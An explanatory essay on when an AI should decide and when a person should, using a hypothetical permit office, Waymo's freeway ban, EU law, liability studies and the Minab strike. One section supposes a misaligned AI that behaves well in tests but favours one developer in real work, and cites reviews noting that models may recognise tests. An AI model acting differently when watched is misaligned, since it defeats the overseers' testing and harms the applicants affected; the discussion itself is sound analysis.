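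It is often right to take decisions away from an AI quickly after an alarm, even if the alarm is probably false. Suppose complaints suggest that the AI now has a fault that makes it err in 20% of cases, with each error costing 2,000. Giving the decisions to clerks for a week costs about 10,400 if the AI is fine and saves about 53,600 if it is faulty. The office should switch to clerks if the chance of a fault is above 10,400 / (10,400 + 53,600), or about 16%.

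Most of the loss comes from being slow to return decisions to the AI. If the office finds after a week that the AI was fine, but its rules keep the decisions with clerks for another eight cycles, it loses about 166,000. In Bara's scheme the loss can be much smaller, since a demotion from Tier 4 to Tier 3 only makes people check more of the output. Demoting quickly and restoring slowly makes sense when mistakes are hard to undo, or when the person who takes over is about as good as the AI. When that person is clearly worse, the office should still demote the AI quickly, but restore it as soon as it has handled a set number of cases without a serious mistake.

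### Withdrawing an AI from one kind of work

An organisation can also take back only the cases in which the AI fails. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, but the taxis continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another car had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic.

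A condition that limits an AI should be one that people or simple software can check without relying on the AI's own judgement. If the DMV had banned the cars only from construction zones, the cars would have had to recognise those zones, which they had failed to do. Freeways, by contrast, are easy to look up on a map. Similarly, the permit office could take back decisions about historic buildings, because a public register lists those buildings.

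Waymo also paused freeway rides outside California, although the order didn't require it. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where the company had allowed freeway driving, including Phoenix and Miami. Cars outside California presumably run much the same software, so a fault in the California cars is evidence that the others have it too.

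This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides. The DMV had imposed an earlier restriction, and the company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but its cars entered construction zones again. The new restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Since the earlier corrections failed, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence than before.

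Waymo can still collect evidence that a repair has worked. The order covers driverless operation and testing, but the company can continue tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A ban on all testing would have made that evidence much harder to collect.

### When the people change

People's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy breast scans in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A system that always passes the same kinds of cases to a person doesn't account for such changes.

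Mou and colleagues trained a system to predict how reliable a person is at each moment from how far into a working session they are and from their recent results. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, using simulated experts whose accuracy drifted. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer for sorting photographs, where the drift followed the records of three real people, and 0.9 to 1.4 points higher for detecting hate speech. For chest X-rays, the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one simulation and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another. The X-ray gains may be too optimistic, because the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

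On the photographs, most of the gain came from the expert's regular pattern over time, and the system lost at most 0.36 points without feedback on the expert's recent answers. An office may therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that gives clerks fewer difficult cases when they usually make more mistakes. Feedback helps more when someone departs from their usual pattern.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a method that keeps learning while experts come and go and their strengths change. Its only feedback is whether the party it chose was right. In one test, it sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories with the help of three simulated experts who gradually swapped specialities, and its accuracy kept rising during the change. In another test, on grainy photographs with experts whose abilities stayed fixed, it got 65.2% right, compared with 61.5% for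 a simpler rule that asked a random expert whenever the AI was less than 50% confident. The mathematical guarantee measures the method against the best single rule chosen in hindsight, which may be poor if a lot changes.

Mou and colleagues point out that a system can't detect that a person has recovered or improved if it rarely passes them cases. The online method addresses this by making some choices at random. In the permit office, the random 5% of applications that clerks decide without seeing the AI's answer would serve the same purpose.

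Skill loss takes longer to appear, and the evidence for it is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

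Research on pilots shows that automation leaves their manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots need these abilities most when the automation fails. By contrast, two reviews of school studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. It is still unclear whether generative AI will have either effect.

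Practice is cheap enough to be worthwhile anyway. Suppose clerks who are out of practice err in 8% of cases instead of 6%. At an error cost of 2,000, each decision they take over from a failed AI would then cost 40 more. If the random 5% sample, which costs 5,400 a year, prevents that loss of skill, it pays for itself in any year in which clerks take over at least 135 decisions, less than a week's work. Bara similarly recommends that teams sometimes do delegated work without AI, partly to see whether their skills have declined.

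### When to review the assignment

The permit office could agree on triggers like these in advance.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version | Rerun old applications, list the negative flips and test new cases before switching |
| The weekly test gives different answers | Treat the service as a new version |
| The mix of applications changes | Recalculate the error rate with the new weights |
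| A new type of application arrives | Clerks decide until the office has tested the AI on it |
| The AI makes a serious mistake | Clerks take over that type until the office has found the cause |
| Clerks make more mistakes without the AI | Give them more practice and recalculate the break-even rate |
| A new version passes a test that earlier ones failed | Consider giving the AI work that clerks now do |
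| Fewer than half of the reviewers' overrides are right | Consider ending the review |

As an AI improves, human review can start to lower accuracy even if the reviewer performs as well as before. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases a year, and a clerk corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of its right answers. If the AI errs in 4% of cases, the clerk corrects 200 mistakes and adds 96, which reduces the total from 400 to 296. If a new version errs in only 1% of cases, the same clerk corrects 50 and adds 99, which raises the total from 100 to 149. This clerk's review adds more mistakes than it corrects once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%.

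The office can detect this by asking a senior colleague to judge the overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the AI. If no more than 41 of 100 overrides were right, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. In the example, where only a third are right, this test would reveal the problem about 95% of the time, but collecting 100 overrides would take eight months. The office could find out sooner by having clerks review the new version's answers to old applications before switching to it.

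If some mistakes do much more harm than others, the office should compare the total harm from the mistakes the clerk corrects with the total harm from those the clerk adds, rather than the number of each. A clerk who wrongly refuses two cafés for every unsafe building they stop may still be worth keeping. If the office ends the review, it should continue to send clerks the random 5% of applications so it can tell whether a later version needs reviewing again.

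## When should a person decide even if the AI is more accurate?

In the permit office, clerks get 6% of applications wrong and the AI gets 4% wrong. If each error costs 200, having clerks decide every application costs 159,000 a year more than having the AI decide, and 200 more applicants get a wrong decision. Having the clerks decide is justified only if there is a reason other than accuracy that is worth at least 159,000 a year.

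### Choices that depend on a person's values

An AI can be more accurate than a person only on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a building has a fire exit. But whether doctors should try to restart a dying patient's heart depends largely on what the patient wants.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested whether an AI could learn such wishes. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told an agent built on GPT-4o what mattered to them, then went through five scenarios with it, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. Participants and the agent agreed on 86.7% of the decisions about resuscitation. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human proxies, such as relatives, misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

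The best objection to leaving medical choices to people is that an AI might represent some patients better than a relative would. Many patients can no longer decide for themselves, so someone or something else has to. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

The two figures come from different tests, though. The participants had just told the agent what they wanted, whereas a real proxy may have to decide years later, when the patient's wishes may have changed. A simple rule, such as attempting resuscitation only when recovery is likely, might also have matched many of the answers. Participants imagined several roles for the agent, including helping people work out their wishes, defending those wishes in family disputes, and acting as a proxy whose decisions a person approves.

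The argument from values is very strong while patients can still decide, because their choice determines the right answer. Once they can't, accuracy matters again, since the question becomes who knows their wishes best.

For the permit office, the argument applies mainly to judging how bad each kind of error is. Elected councillors should probably decide how much worse it is to approve an unsafe café than to refuse a safe one, because that is a value judgement. An AI can then apply their answer to 10,000 applications.

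### Someone who can answer for the decision

People who lose a permit, a job or their freedom may feel they are owed a decision-maker who listens to them, gives reasons and takes responsibility. An AI can write an explanation, but people can't hold it responsible by suing it, dismissing it or voting it out.

The objection is that a person can answer for a decision without making it. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions that their officials make, and Bara's framework gives every AI output a named human owner. Applicants also have an interest in getting the right decision, since a café closed by a clerk's mistake stays closed even if the clerk apologises.

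The office could let the AI decide and offer anyone who objects a hearing with a clerk who can change the result. If one applicant in ten asked for a hearing, and each hearing took as long as an ordinary decision, the hearings would cost 12,000 a year in clerks' time, compared with 120,000 for having clerks decide everything. A hearing afterwards is a poor substitute for having a person decide first when the harm is immediate, as with an arrest, or when people don't know that they can object.

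### A person can refuse an unlawful order

During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and got some of the villagers out. A government that needs thousands of people to carry out an unlawful order has to worry that some will refuse or tell a journalist. It has less to worry about if it needs only software it controls. The protection people provide by refusing or speaking out matters in very rare cases, so it hardly affects an average error rate.

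People may obey unlawful orders, as most of the soldiers ordered to kill civilians at My Lai did. They also sometimes refuse lawful ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Developers can also train an AI to refuse unlawful requests, although whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it to comply.

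The argument is therefore strongest for police, soldiers and prison officers, and rather weak for café permits, because a court can correct an unlawful refusal. Even in an army, it justifies placing people only at the points where they could stop an operation, which takes far fewer people than assigning one to every calculation.

### What accuracy tests can't show

Testing more cases eventually reveals even rare mistakes, unless the AI behaves differently during tests. Suppose the permit AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If it can tell a test from real work, and approves every application from one property developer but only in real work, no number of test cases would reveal the problem.

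In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

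Confidence that rests mainly on models' limited capability should shrink as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic lists as one limit of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

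People have hidden motives too. A clerk can take a bribe and still do well in every audit. But a corrupt clerk affects only their own cases, while a fault in the AI can affect every case.

A more serious objection is that a human decision-maker may not help. People who miss an AI's ordinary mistakes will probably also miss deliberate ones. Human approval is most useful for plainly dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. For other actions, it may be safer to limit what the AI can access. METR was also concerned with catastrophic harm, which gives the permit office little reason to keep clerks deciding café applications.

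### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

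An organisation can't avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the AI's decision as a formality. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a permit office in the EU let its AI refuse a permit to a self-employed café owner, it would probably need a law that allowed this.

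Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

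Neither article requires a person to make or approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the duties that lawmakers agreed to postpone. The amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules start to apply in 2028.

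### Is required review real control?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may do harm, because they make it acceptable to use flawed algorithms and let agencies and suppliers blame the staff who were supposed to catch the mistakes.

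The permit office's figures show how the first problem can arise. Suppose a supplier offers an AI that errs in 14% of cases. If each error costs 200, the AI would cost 28.10 per case, compared with 24 for a clerk, so the office should turn it down. The supplier then suggests that clerks review every decision, which costs 4 per review plus 12 for each case they redo. If the clerks catch half of the mistakes, the cost falls to 19.78 per case, and the AI appears worth buying. If they actually catch only one in ten, the cost is 29.64, which is more than using the AI without review.

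One reply to Green is that the law can require more than a person's presence. Articles 14 and 26 do, since they mention automation bias, training and authority. But telling people about automation bias doesn't eliminate it, and a fully qualified overseer can still miss most errors.

Another reply is that agencies might use the same flawed systems without any review, leaving the public with nobody to complain to. This is a fair argument for hearings and appeals, which don't depend on a clerk spotting errors unprompted, but a weaker one for having clerks routinely approve decisions.

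Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan. This would take longer than adding a signature box, but it would have stopped the office from buying the AI above.

### Why liability can push people to agree

Even skilled reviewers may keep quiet if disagreeing with the AI could make them lose a lawsuit. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published a study of mock jurors in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, which Bettelheim reported on in November 2026. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung disease. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI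 was involved, whether it found the problem, and whether jurors learned its error rate. The table shows how often jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often it misses things | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

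In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer that the radiologist had missed. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

Suppose a radiologist sees 1,000 AI warnings that look like false alarms, of which 20 are real. If the radiologist dismisses them all and all 20 patients sue, jurors like these would side with about 15 of the patients, compared with 11 if there had been no AI. Ordering another scan for everyone avoids most of that risk, and the radiologist doesn't pay for the 980 unnecessary ones. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. It also means that when a radiologist agrees with the AI, the hospital can no longer tell whether the radiologist believed the warning or was afraid to dismiss it.

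The study is limited because jurors read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, and few real court cases exist to compare the results with. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed bad advice from an AI.

A hospital can reduce the pressure somewhat by having radiologists read scans twice. In a follow-up study described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, while 53% blamed one who had read it twice. But the second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI.

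Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors when AI products harm patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the association has also published a brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI would make disagreeing with it even riskier by comparison, so any such law would also have to protect doctors who reasonably override the AI.

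### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. In March, Michigan Public (2026) cited an unnamed US official who said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

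Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI-powered program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the Minab strike.

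Accounts of the cause differ:

- Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Its report adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photos.
- Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
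- Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than that. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.
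- Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, EconoTimes reports.

The Pentagon has not published the findings that would settle this. According to Egypt Independent, investigators sent them to US Central Command in April, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study. In early July, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Lawmakers demanded their release on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon still had not released them by November 26, Newsweek reports.

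The explanations are compatible, since a person may have approved the strike while relying on both Maven and an old file. If CNN's sources are right, there were warnings, but people didn't take the time to act on them. If nobody compared the satellite photos, the person who approved the strike may have had no reason to refuse. Either way, a human decision would have given the children little protection, and being able to refuse an unlawful order doesn't help if the person doesn't know the target is a school. None of this shows whether Maven would have done better or worse without human approval.

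### What a human decision-maker needs

A person can add something to a decision only under certain conditions:

- Time. A clerk who costs 12 per decision and gets 4 for a review has a third of the usual time. That may be enough to look for a missing certificate, but not to decide whether a building is safe.
- Information. The clerk needs the original documents, their dates and any warnings attached to them, as well as the AI's summary. They also need enough practice to understand what they are reading.
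- Authority to refuse. The clerk must be able to stop a permit without first persuading a manager, and the permit must not take effect while the clerk is still reading.
- No penalty for refusing. A clerk who has to explain every override, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve. The office should ask for reasons in a sample of both, and it shouldn't punish a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

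The office can use its records to see whether the review is more than a formality. If the AI errs in 4% of cases, clerks who catch half of its mistakes would change about 200 decisions a year. If they change only five, either they are missing nearly all of the mistakes or they don't feel free to correct them. The office should then use an anonymous survey to ask the clerks which it is.

If the office can't provide these conditions for all 10,000 applications, it could provide them for the few hundred where a human decision matters most, such as orders to close a business. For the rest, it should tell applicants that an AI decides and name the manager who is responsible for its decisions.
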